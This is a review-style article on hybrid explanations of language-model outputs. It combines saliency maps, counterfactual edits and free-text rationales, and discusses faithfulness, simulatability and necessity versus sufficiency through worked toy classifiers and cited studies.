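# Hybrid explanations for language models: combining saliency maps, counterfactuals and free-text rationales

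## Three kinds of explanation and how they are judged

A hybrid explanation of a language model's output combines at least two of three kinds of explanation: scores for the words of the input, an edited input that changes the output, and reasons in ordinary sentences. The computation behind a single output involves too many parameters for anyone to follow, so researchers build simplified accounts of it. These accounts give someone deciding whether to rely on a model, such as a fact-checker, more to go on than the output alone. Researchers combine the three kinds because they provide different information about the same output.

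### One review, explained four ways

Suppose a language model is used as a classifier that gives each text one of two labels, and it labels the review "The film is dull, slow and long" as "negative" with a probability of 0.96. The table gives four explanations of that output, with illustrative numbers. The saliency map and the highlight count as one kind because both point to words in the input.

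| Explanation | What the reader sees | What the reader wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The 0.00, film −0.01, is 0.00, dull 0.31, slow 0.16, and 0.00, long 0.07 | Which words mattered, and how much? |
| Highlight | The film is **dull**, **slow** and **long** | Which words were the basis of the output? |
| Counterfactual | "The film is gripping, brisk and long": positive | What change would alter the output? |
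| Free-text rationale | "A film that bores its viewers and drags on has failed to entertain them, so the review is negative." | What reasoning connects the review with the label? |

A saliency map, often called a feature attribution, gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) writes the map as a list of scores s₁ … sₙ for the tokens w₁ … wₙ. A token's score is positive if it pushes towards the label and negative if it pushes against it. On a screen, the scores usually appear as a heat map, with one colour for positive scores and another for negative ones.

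The scores in the table were computed by deleting one word at a time. Without "dull", the probability of "negative" falls from 0.96 to 0.65, so "dull" scores 0.31. Without "film", the probability rises by 0.01, so "film" scores −0.01. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) groups deletion, masking and replacement as perturbation methods and distinguishes them from several other families. Gradient methods compute how steeply the output would change if the vector of numbers representing a token shifted slightly. LIME tries many altered versions of the input, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on them, and uses that model's weights as the scores. Shapley methods average a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens. These methods can give different scores for the same output.

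A saliency map with one score per word also can't show when two words matter only together. Sun therefore describes maps that score pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases. These maps suit a model that compares a claim with evidence, where a name in the claim may matter only because it also appears in the evidence.

A highlight marks each word as selected or not, without a score. It often covers whole snippets of text rather than scattered tokens, as *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022) points out. The simplest way to make one is to keep the words whose saliency scores exceed a threshold. Another is to build the selection into the model, as Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) explain in *CREST*. One component reads the whole text and produces a mask z of ones and zeros. A second component receives only the words marked one and classifies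 the text from them. For a text of n words, a budget B limits the mask to at most ⌈Bn⌉ ones. The review has seven words, so a budget of 40 per cent allows three.

A counterfactual must stay close to the original text and change the output of the model being explained. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) defines the counterfactual of a film review as a second review with a minimal number of edits and a different classification. Treviso and colleagues list four properties that researchers look for: validity (the label differs), closeness, fluency, and diversity across the edits that a method produces. Researchers also use edited texts as training data, where validity only requires that the text now deserves another label, but an edit used as an explanation must change the output of the model in question. If the classifier still labelled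 "The film is gripping, brisk and long" as negative, that sentence would not be a counterfactual for this classifier, even if it sounds favourable to a human reader.

A program has to search for such an edit. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) describe a simple procedure that samples variations of the input, keeps those that receive the other label, and picks the one with the fewest changed words. If several tie, it picks the one whose internal representation in the model is closest to that of the original. It then orders the edits into a path, so a reader can see how each step shifts the model's evidence for one label over the other. In the example, a search might find that replacing "dull" with "gripping" leaves the label negative, but that also replacing "slow" with "brisk" changes it, with "long" left in place.

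The free-text rationale contains something absent from the other three explanations. Nothing in the review mentions viewers or entertainment. The sentence brings in the background assumption that a film ought to hold its audience, and thereby connects the adjectives with the verdict. A language model generates such text word by word, and Sun distinguishes three arrangements according to what the text can depend on:

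- In predict-then-explain systems the label ŷ comes first, and the explanation z depends on the input x and on the label: z ~ p(z | x, ŷ).
- In explain-then-predict systems the explanation depends on the input alone, z ~ p(z | x), and the label follows from both: ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, z).
- In joint systems a single model learns to produce the two together: (z, ŷ) ~ p(z, ŷ | x).

In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This is the same order as in explain-then-predict, although researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting mainly to get better answers. A self-explanation is one that the explained model itself produces on request, whether as a free-text rationale, a saliency map or a counterfactual.

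### Faithful, plausible, predictive

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it by how closely the explanation matches ones that humans have written or marked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that much research conflates the two. They give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to give reasons for another component's decisions. Its explanations are plausible because they imitate human ones, but they are not necessarily faithful. The rationale in the table could come from such a generator. The classifier may have learned only that "dull" and "slow" turn up in negative reviews, in which case it did not use the viewers' boredom to reach its decision.

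The gap matters most when a decision depends on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how well an explanation convinces people of the prediction, whether or not the model was correct, and treats pursuing it as an ethical issue.

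Tests of faithfulness are indirect because no one has a record of the model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. For saliency maps and highlights, the usual test is erasure. Researchers delete the marked words and check that the model's confidence drops (comprehensiveness), then keep only the marked words and check that the output survives (sufficiency). Together, these checks roughly test whether the words are necessary or sufficient for the output. Sun describes a known weakness of erasure, which is that a string like "dull slow long" is unlike the texts the model learned from, so a change in output may be partly due to the unusual input. Heat maps also rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out but do not endorse.

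Erasure does not work on a free-text rationale, because the rationale's sentences are not part of the input. Sun describes a common substitute from Atanasova and colleagues, in which the tester inserts a word into the input. If the output changes, a faithful explanation of the new output should mention that word. For example, if inserting "Finnish" before "film" changed the label to positive, a rationale that praised the pacing but did not mention "Finnish" would fail. Critics object that this test checks only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the same internal computation lies behind the label and the explanation. Every available test is open to some such objection, and any explanation must depart from the computation somewhere because it simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree therefore seems sensible.

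Simulatability tests an explanation against the model's behaviour rather than its internals. An explanation does well if a person, or another model standing in for one, can use it to predict the explained model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what must change for the model to produce a different one. Hase and Bansal changed the second task because collecting edits from people is hard at scale. Their participants see a ready-made edited input and predict the model's output on it. Most later work uses "counterfactual simulation" in this sense.

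The word "counterfactual" thus has two uses. In a simulation test, it means an edited input on which the reader has to predict the model's output, which may or may not change. In the table, it means an explanation that consists of an edited input on which the output, by definition, does change.

An explanation can pass a forward simulation test just by revealing the label. The rationale in the table ends "so the review is negative", so a reader can state the label without learning anything about the classifier. The bare sentence "This review is negative" would work just as well, but it would fail a counterfactual test because it doesn't help the reader predict the output for an altered review. Explanations that aren't prose can also reveal the label. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal showed to participants included the predicted output, so they took the explained reviews and the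 test reviews from separate sets, and measured how well people predicted before and after seeing explanations. They also balanced the test items between correct and incorrect outputs so that participants could not succeed by judging the reviews instead of the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, apply the same comparison with a language model as the predictor. They score its predictions without the explanation and then with it, and take the difference, Δ = Score⁽²⁾ − Score⁽¹⁾, as the explanation's contribution.

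*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a plausible explanation that fails the counterfactual test. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, the language model GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mainly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its facts are right. A reader would therefore expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, it answered no.

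Chen and colleagues turn such checks into two measures, precision and generality. Precision is the share of related inputs on which the reader's inference from the explanation matches the model's output. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those inputs, so an explanation scores higher if it supports predictions about a wide range of cases. If the explanation does not support a prediction for an input, the reader may abstain, and that input is not counted. For example, a reader told that "omnivores can use chopsticks" can infer that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, but would abstain if told only that "omnivores can eat meat". Hase and Bansal instead make participants predict on every input, because they argue that allowing abstentions favours explanations that apply to very few cases. Generality partly addresses this concern by measuring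 how narrow an explanation is.

Researchers disagree about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. Chen and colleagues regard it as a special case of faithfulness in which a human has to predict the model's behavior. They consider a model's raw weights a perfectly faithful but useless explanation, since no person could predict anything from them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging faithfulness by people's performance at all. They describe an imaginary system whose heat map marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users learn to trust the maps that mark content words and make better decisions, although by design no map has anything to do with the model's computation.

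That example is a bigger problem for tests of whether explanations help people decide well, which Sun calls utility, than for tests of simulatability, because random words would not help anyone predict the label of an altered review. But simulatability tests have a milder version of the same problem. A reader who believes the sentence about bored viewers will correctly predict "negative" for "The film is tedious", even if the classifier merely reacts to certain adjectives. Correct predictions over many varied inputs are therefore evidence for an explanation, but they do not establish that it describes how the model arrived at its outputs.

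### What makes an explanation a hybrid

Since saliency methods disagree, one could run three of them on the review and average the scores for each word. The average may be steadier than any single map, but it is not a hybrid explanation, because it still shows only which words mattered and not what change would alter the label. What Hong and Roth call a hybrid template is not one either. It names the most influential sentence in a passage and then the most influential tokens within that sentence, and both parts are saliency scores.

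Contrastive explanations are easy to mistake for hybrids. They answer the question "why this output and not that one?", and many philosophers and psychologists hold that people understand all explanations in this way, against some alternative. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings et al., 2022) separates two sorts of alternative. The alternative may be imaginary, as in "why did the classifier output 'negative' for this review instead of 'positive'?", or it may have really happened, as in "why did it output 'negative' for this review and 'positive' for yesterday's?" Neither question requires an edited input. Saliency alone can support an answer to the first, such as "negative and not positive, mainly because of *dull*", and the second compares two real texts. A contrastive explanation becomes a hybrid only if it combines two of the three kinds,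 for example by adding the smallest edit that would have produced "positive" to a saliency explanation.

Researchers combine these kinds of explanation in two ways. In a side-by-side combination, the reader sees several explanations of one output, each from a different method. Hase and Bansal's Composite, for example, shows LIME scores next to the set of edits that changes the label. It also adds two forms from outside the three kinds, a rule that predicts the output and a similar example from the training data. They built it on the hypothesis that methods with different approaches provide complementary information. Because the methods are separate, their explanations can also conflict, and the reader has to decide how to interpret a word that has a high score but isn't changed in the edits.

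In a generative combination, a method uses one kind of explanation to produce another. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) introduces two such algorithms, LIME-C and SHAP-C. Each ranks the input features by their saliency scores and tests whether the top feature alone is enough to change the class. If it is not, the algorithm tests the top two together, and so on up to a limit of 30 features. Because it follows the ranking, the algorithm does not have to try every set of features.

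Prompts can achieve something similar. An example in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) starts from a review that calls a film dull and predictable and complains that it "failed to engage the audience". The prompt lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage" as important, then asks the language model to change a minimal set of those words, and no others, so that the classification becomes positive. In the edited review the film is engaging and enjoyable and "managed to engage the audience", so only "engage" is unchanged from the list. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* works in the opposite direction, with a prompt that supplies a review and its counterfactual and asks for the three words that mattered most. Other methods start from a saliency map or a highlight and produce prose, either by putting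 the scores into sentences (verbalization) or by steering a language model towards the marked words as it writes its reasons.

The reader of a generative combination may see only the final explanation, and an error in the first can pass into it without any visible sign. How serious this is depends on the type of the final explanation. If a poor ranking of words is used to edit a review, anyone with access to the classifier can run the edited review through it and see whether the label changes, but there is no such simple check for prose generated from the same ranking.

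## The argument for combining them

The hypothesis behind Hase and Bansal's Composite, that different methods complement one another, amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. Each kind of explanation answers one question about an output and leaves others open.
2. Readers fill the open questions with guesses, some of them wrong.
3. Another kind of explanation supplies a missing answer.
4. The added answer is true of the same model.
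5. The reader can use the answers together.

If all five premises hold, a hybrid explanation gives its reader a more accurate picture of the model than any of its parts would alone. But the premises can fail separately. For example, a free-text rationale that fills a gap with a false claim about the model may leave the reader worse off than the gap did.

### One question each

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a word can matter to a classifier's output. A word can be necessary, meaning that changing it would change the output, or sufficient, meaning that the output stays the same as long as the word does. In the paper's example, "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for a perfect classifier, because hate speech needs a target group and "I hate oranges" has none. It should not be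 sufficient, because merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

A saliency map with one score per word combines how necessary and how sufficient the word is for a prediction into a single number. Balkır and colleagues compute a separate score for each, and they found that the two scores for words naming social groups corresponded to different kinds of false alarm. If the word "women" is nearly sufficient for a classifier to flag a sentence, they expected the classifier to flag harmless sentences like "I live with two women". If mentioning the target group is hardly necessary, they expected the classifier to flag abuse of things that are not people, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower."

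Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) go further in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, calling the two notions the building blocks of all successful explanations. This claim is hard to reconcile with free-text rationales. The assumption that a film ought to hold its audience connects "dull" with "negative", but it is not a feature of the review, so nobody can change it or keep it fixed there. The first premise therefore seems true in the loose sense that each kind of explanation leaves something unanswered. A saliency map can leave unanswered even part of the question it appears to answer.

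### What readers fill in

The claim that readers guess comes mainly from Jacovi and colleagues, who base it on research into how people explain behaviour. People tend to treat whatever produced an event as an actor with a mind that represents the world. They do this even with simple moving shapes, and they do it with AI systems. From this research Jacovi and colleagues take four components of an explanation:

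- Representation causes are facts in the world that shaped how the actor represents it.
- The internal representation is how the actor takes the world to be, rightly or wrongly.
- External causes are facts that affected the outcome without affecting the representation.
- The contrast case is the alternative against which the explanation sets what happened.

The running example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car drove at 50, hit a bump its sensors had not detected, and left the road. The sign and the debris are representation causes. The software's reading of the limit as 50 is the internal representation. The bump is an external cause, since the car would have misread the sign with or without it. A contrast case might be the same road last week, when the camera was clean and the car kept to 20.

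When an explanation omits a component, the reader is likely to supply one. Jacovi and colleagues went through several families of methods with this in mind, including saliency maps, methods that retrieve influential training examples, methods that look for human concepts inside a network, and generated free-text rationales. Every method lacked at least one component. (External causes played no part in this, because they concern things like water damage to a robot and not the model itself.)

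A saliency map shows which part of a text caused a model's internal representation, but not what that representation is or which contrast case to compare the text with. Suppose a classifier labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the map marks "Mexican". One reader may imagine the alternative "Best Indian I've ever had!" and conclude that the classifier responds to countries. Another may think of "Best fish I've ever had!" and conclude that it responds to types of food. The two readers will expect different outputs on the next review, and the map gives neither of them a reason to reconsider.

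To measure what a word contributes, a program has to replace it with something, such as a gap, a mask symbol or another word. The saliency map shows the resulting score but not the replacement, even though the score can depend heavily on it. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. Their classifier has two features between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. They explained its output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 with SHAP, a common program for estimating Shapley values. When each feature was replaced with its median, SHAP gave x₁ a score of 1.0 and x₂ a score of 0.0. When the replacements came from the whole training set, the scores were 0.69 and 0.28.

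Replacing x₂ with its median of 0.5 gives a sum of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, which just reaches the threshold, so the output doesn't change and x₂ gets a score of 0.0. Lowering x₂ to 0.49 would change the output. A reader who sees only the score will wrongly conclude that x₂ is irrelevant.

Jacovi and colleagues did not assess counterfactual edits to texts, but in their terms such an edit would supply a representation cause and an explicit contrast case while omitting the internal representation. A free-text rationale can describe the internal representation but omit its cause. If a system labels a picture of a cat "carnivore" and adds "because it has whiskers", the sentence describes how the model represents the picture but does not reveal that the model may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. A saliency map with high scores on the grass would reveal this.

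This argument concerns an imagined reader, so it shows that an incomplete explanation permits wrong guesses but not how often real readers make them. It also does not establish that a second explanation is the remedy. Jacovi and colleagues also recommend letting people question the system and revise their ideas when an output contradicts them, and a reader who can type in "Best fish I've ever had!" may not need to be given the contrast case. They define a successful explanation as one that leaves the reader with a coherent picture, free of contradictions with the outputs observed so far. Faithfulness helps with that, but their definition does not require it, so the argument for combining explanations needs a separate premise about truth.

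### A classifier small enough to check

The easiest way to see whether one kind of explanation supplies what another lacks is to use a model whose every output is known. Mothilal and colleagues use a classifier with three features, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. Applied to text, the features could record whether a review contains the words "boring", "clumsy" and "loud", and an output of 1 could mean "negative". The review to explain contains all three words, so x = (1, 1, 1) and the sum is 0.6.

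Removing "boring" lowers the sum to 0.2 and changes the output to 0. Removing either "clumsy" or "loud" alone lowers the sum to 0.5 and leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers the sum to 0.4 and changes the output to 0. The smallest counterfactuals therefore change x₁ alone, or x₂ and x₃ together.

A saliency map can show the Shapley values of the output against a baseline of (0, 0, 0). To compute them, one switches the features on one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and credits the feature that turns the output from 0 to 1. Feature x₁ gets the credit in the four orders where it comes second or third, and the other two features get it in one order each, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A free-text rationale might be "The reviewer found the film boring, clumsy and loud, so the review is negative."

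Changing nothing but the threshold brings out what each explanation omits.

| Threshold | The output is 1 when | Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) | Smallest changes that give 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | all three features are 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | x₁, or x₂, or x₃ |
| 0.5 | x₁ and at least one other are 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | x₁, or x₂ with x₃ |
| 0.3 | x₁ is 1 | 1, 0, 0 | x₁ |
| 0.2 | x₁ is 1, or both others are | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | x₁ with x₂, or x₁ with x₃ |

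The saliency map is the same at thresholds 0.5 and 0.2, but removing "boring" changes the output only at 0.5, so a reader can't tell from the map whether the removal would matter. The counterfactual without "boring" is valid at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, but it doesn't show that the word's share of the credit rises from a third to the whole across those thresholds. A reader who has both the map and one smallest counterfactual can tell all four rows apart, which neither explanation allows alone.

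The rationale is the least specific of the three explanations. It fits 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 equally well, and it would read the same if the weights were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, with "clumsy" contributing the most. A more careful writer could add "mainly because it is boring", but the rationale would still fit both 0.5 and 0.2.

Mothilal and colleagues formalize the difference using actual causality, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of what makes one particular event the cause of another. A set of feature values is a but-for cause of an output if changing those values alone changes the output, and changing any smaller part of the set does not. In the example, x₁ = 1 is a but-for cause. An actual cause only has to pass a weaker test, in which the change makes a difference once certain other features have been set to chosen values. All three values are actual causes by this test, since x₂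 would decide the output if x₃ were 0.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), Chockler and Halpern note that this version departs from Halpern's definition, which lets one hold other features only at their actual values. They regard the discrepancy as an apparent oversight. In the example, x₃ is actually 1, so under his definition x₂ = 1 is not a cause on its own. The pair x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 is a cause, and the second counterfactual changes this same pair.

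Features rarely guarantee an output or make all the difference to it, so Mothilal and colleagues measure both properties by degree. For a feature value xⱼ = a and an output y\*:

α = Pr(xⱼ = a is a cause of y\* | xⱼ = a, y = y\*)

β = Pr(y = y\* | xⱼ ← a)

The arrow means setting the feature to a, whatever its value was before. Necessity, α, is the share of cases where the value is a cause of the output, among cases with this value and this output. Sufficiency, β, is the share of all cases in which setting the value yields the output. If all eight inputs of the toy classifier are equally likely and only but-for causes count, x₁ = 1 has α = 1 and β = 3/4. For each of the other two features, α and β are both 1/2. Setting both x₁ and x₂ to 1 guarantees the output, so that pair has β = 1.

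According to Mothilal and colleagues, counterfactual methods are meant to measure α, while LIME and Shapley methods are meant to measure β. The second pairing is only approximate. In the table, when the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.2, α for x₁ falls from 1 to 3/4 and β rises from 3/4 to 1, but the Shapley value stays at 2/3. A Shapley value thus mixes necessity with sufficiency, which is one more reason to show a counterfactual beside it.

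A theorem limits this argument, though. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a given output determine the minimal sets whose change can overturn it, and vice versa. Each set of one kind is a minimal hitting set for the sets of the other kind, which means that it contains at least one member of each of them and nothing superfluous. In the toy classifier at threshold 0.5, the minimal sets that can overturn the output are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. A minimal set that hits both must contain x₁ and either x₂ or x₃, which gives {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, exactly the pairs that guarantee the output.

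A complete list of counterfactual changes would already contain the information about sufficiency. But readers of explanations don't get complete lists, and nobody could compute one for a language model, because every word has thousands of possible replacements. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, note that the logical methods behind such proofs run efficiently only on linear or monotonic models. In a monotonic model, restoring more of the original input never undoes the original output, which isn't true of image classifiers. Kelly and Chockler found a network that labelled both a photograph and a small patch of it "ladybug", but changed the patch's label to "eft", a young newt, after they restored a few more of the original pixels. If text classifiers behave similarly, the usual check of whether a highlight is sufficient,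 which keeps only the marked words, doesn't show that the output would stay the same with some of the other words restored.

### LIME and SHAP against counterfactuals

The scores and counterfactuals are exact in a toy classifier, but methods for real models estimate them. Mothilal and colleagues therefore checked whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient in practice. They used three data sets of tabular data rather than text. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult-Income, 8 features), whether a borrower will repay a loan (LendingClub, 8 features) and whether a borrower is a good credit risk (German-Credit, 20 features).

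For 200 cases from each data set, they searched for counterfactuals with two programs, DiCE, which looks for a varied set, and one based on an older method by Wachter and colleagues. To measure necessity, they let the program change only one of the three top-ranked features and counted the distinct, valid counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they froze that feature, let all the others change, and recorded how far the success rate dropped.

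On German-Credit, no top-ranked feature reached a necessity of 50 per cent, and many were below 30 per cent. Changing the features outside the top three nearly always produced a counterfactual. Sufficiency was near zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit, because the programs found almost as many counterfactuals when the top feature was held fixed as when it could change. LendingClub was a partial exception. It has one dominant feature, a loan grade assigned by the lender, which LIME ranked first in 98 per cent of cases and SHAP in 73 per cent. Changing LIME's top feature there nearly always produced one counterfactual, but the feature's sufficiency, measured with DiCE, was still below 20 per cent.

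Mothilal and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. The test's design makes LIME and SHAP look somewhat worse than they are. On German-Credit, the test compares one feature with seventeen others acting together. They also asked for up to eight distinct counterfactuals per case, and a feature with only two values can produce just one on its own. When they allowed all three top features to change at once, necessity rose, but it stayed under 100 per cent whenever they asked for more than one counterfactual.

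The toy classifier shows a bigger problem with the sufficiency measure. With x₁ fixed at 1, a search can still overturn the output by changing x₂ and x₃, so x₁ scores zero on the experiment's measure even though its β is 3/4. A near-zero score means that a feature does not guarantee the output when a program searches for changes to the other features that would overturn it. The feature may still strongly support the output in ordinary cases.

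Mothilal and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changes across a set of them. On German-Credit, the scores from DiCE correlated with those from LIME and SHAP at below 0.25, and sometimes negatively. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two in 98 per cent of cases. Ignatiev and colleagues, by contrast, report a strong correlation between SHAP and their own "why not?" explanations. Some of this difference may arise because DiCE is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, so it changes features that a search for the single easiest change would ignore.

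Such disagreements could arise because the methods measure different things, but also because they measure poorly. The researchers also studied a network that predicts hospital admissions from 222 features, and found almost no correlation between the scores from LIME and SHAP, although both are saliency methods. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also describes necessary and sufficient features as complementary, but adds that many common methods fail to identify either reliably. The toy classifier is therefore better evidence for complementarity than the correlations are.

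The experiments are at most suggestive for text. Mothilal and colleagues expect top-ranked features to be less sufficient as the number of features grows, and even a short review has more words than the German-Credit dataset has columns. But their analysis treats features as independent, while the words in a text depend on each other.

### Where the reasons come from

A free-text rationale can add knowledge from outside the input, which none of these measures can capture. The saliency map of "The film is dull, slow and long" gives "slow" a score of 0.16, and an edit can show that replacing the word helps to change the label. Neither explains why slowness should count against a film when it counts in favour of a cooker designed for stews. A rationale can explain that people go to films to be entertained and that a slow story often loses their attention. A reader can then form expectations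 about other reviews. "I checked my watch twice" should count against a film, although it shares no words with the first review, while "the slow-motion fight is a triumph" should not.

However, this knowledge may belong only to the person or model that wrote the sentence. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a generator trained on human-written explanations might write "because it eats meat" for the picture of the cat. Cats do eat meat, and that is a good reason to call one a carnivore, but the picture does not show it, and possibly nothing in the classifier corresponds to it. When a language model explains its own output, the writer and the explained model are the same, but the rationale can still mislead because the model may have learned a good reason without using it for that output.

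Free-text rationales can therefore add the most of the three kinds, but they are also the least certain to be true of the model. Saliency maps and counterfactuals can partly check them. If "slow" has a saliency score of zero, the sentence about slow stories probably doesn't describe this classifier. A high score is less informative, because the classifier may be reacting to the word alone.

To separate the two possibilities, someone can add "slow" to a sentence where it doesn't imply boredom, and compare the classifier's output for "The last scene is tender and lovely" and "The last scene is slow, tender and lovely". If the added word pushes the classifier towards "negative", the classifier is reacting to the word rather than to the idea that the audience was bored, which refutes the rationale. If it doesn't, the rationale has passed one test, though no number of such tests can prove that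 the classifier reasons as the rationale describes.

### What an edited input shows about causes

Counterfactuals are the secure part of a hybrid in one respect, since the new label is easy to check. But it overstates their value to claim, as is common, that they show what caused the output while a saliency map shows only what was correlated with it.

A classifier might label the review "A dull, slow and clumsy film, poorly acted and badly lit" negative and the edited version, "A gripping, brisk and graceful film, superbly acted and beautifully lit", positive. The new label shows that the five word changes together were enough to change the prediction, but not which of them mattered. Perhaps changing "dull" and "poorly" would have sufficed, and the search program changed the other three words because its search was imperfect or because the result read better.

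Even a single replacement is ambiguous, since it removes one word and adds another. The label may have changed because "dull" was removed or because "gripping" was added. Only the effect of removing "dull" would be evidence about why the model gave the original review its label.

Testing every version of an edit that includes only some of its changes would settle much of this, but an edit with five changes has 30 such versions, and one with ten has 1,022. A saliency map can narrow down which to test. If "dull" and "poorly" have by far the highest scores, one can change those two first, then restore each in turn to see whether the edit needs both. LIME-C and SHAP-C use the same shortcut to search for counterfactuals. The experiments on income and credit data give it some support, since features with higher scores were generally more necessary, although the top features were seldom enough on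 their own to change an output.

LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult-Income was an exception to this pattern, and in the hospital data its third-ranked feature yielded almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. A ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to which features to test first, but it is not a good replacement for testing them.

Balkır and colleagues instead build word scores from many edits. To score the necessity of "women" in "I hate women", their program repeatedly masks random groups of words that include it. A language model fills the gaps with new phrases of one to seven tokens, and the program checks whether the classifier still labels the result hateful. If an edit replaces k words, each gets 1/k of the credit. For a single edit, this equal split is only a convention and, as with the film review, doesn't show which word mattered. Over many edits with different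 groups, however, a word that makes no difference will usually score lower than one that does.

To deal with the ambiguity of replacements, Balkır and colleagues trained the language model that fills the gaps only on posts labelled neutral, so the new words are unlikely to be hateful themselves. Users can also inspect the edited sentences and judge whether the comparisons behind a score were sensible.

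A saliency ranking can fail completely when any one of several words is enough to produce the prediction. Chockler and Halpern describe an election in which a candidate needs only one of three votes to win and receives all three, so changing a single vote doesn't affect the result. The same would be true of a review with three damning words, any of which is enough for a "negative" label. A map that deletes one word at a time may then score all three near zero and provide no candidate words, whereas Shapley values would divide the credit equally between them.

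Explaining why a classifier found nothing raises a related difficulty. Chockler and Halpern argue that when a classifier reports "no tumour" on a brain scan, there is no obvious ranking of pixels to start from, because a tumour could have been anywhere. Balkır and colleagues avoid this problem in text by explaining only the label "hateful", since they think it makes little sense to ask why "I would like some coffee" is not hate speech.

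A saliency map can at best help establish which words mattered. Even a complete set of edits doesn't show what happened inside the model. If the toy classifier's weights are changed from 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the threshold stays at 0.5, its output is the same on all eight inputs. A list of rules that involves no addition would also give the same outputs. All three therefore have the same counterfactuals and the same Shapley values. A gradient method with access to the sum could distinguish the two sets of weights, which is one reason it matters how a saliency map was made.

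Edits can also miss an actual cause. In a well-known example that Chockler and Halpern repeat, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, because the bottle would have broken without it. Halpern's definition still counts her throw as a cause, because if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit and remove her throw, the bottle does not break.

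A network could similarly have a backup route to "negative" that becomes active only when "dull" is missing. Deleting the word would then leave the label unchanged, even though "dull" had produced it in the original text. To discover this, a researcher would have to hold part of the network fixed while changing the input, which is impossible by editing the text alone.

A counterfactual is thus sound causal evidence, but only of how a whole edit affects an output. A saliency map helps locate that effect within the edit. Neither these methods nor an unchecked rationale establishes the mechanism.

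### Using the answers together

Even if every added answer were true, the reader would have to fit them together, and the combined explanation can be very large. Kelly and Chockler define an explanation of an image as complete if its pixels are both sufficient and necessary for the label, and they add a stricter version that must also preserve the network's original confidence. The network labelled one photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small patch was enough to produce the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. The explanation that met the stricter definition covered 82 per cent of the picture, so it would hardly help anyone see what the network had relied on. Kelly and Chockler do not claim that such explanations are easier for people to interpret.

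The other difficulty is that the explanations can seem to conflict. In the hospital study, LIME suggested that the model relied mainly on patients' complaints, which would make it look fair, while DiCE's counterfactuals showed that changing demographic details could also alter a prediction. Both can be correct, because a feature that usually has little influence may still change the prediction in a close case. But readers have to know that LIME estimates typical influence and DiCE looks for ways to change the outcome. A reader who doesn't know this may believe whichever explanation they prefer, and only experiments with readers can show how common this is.

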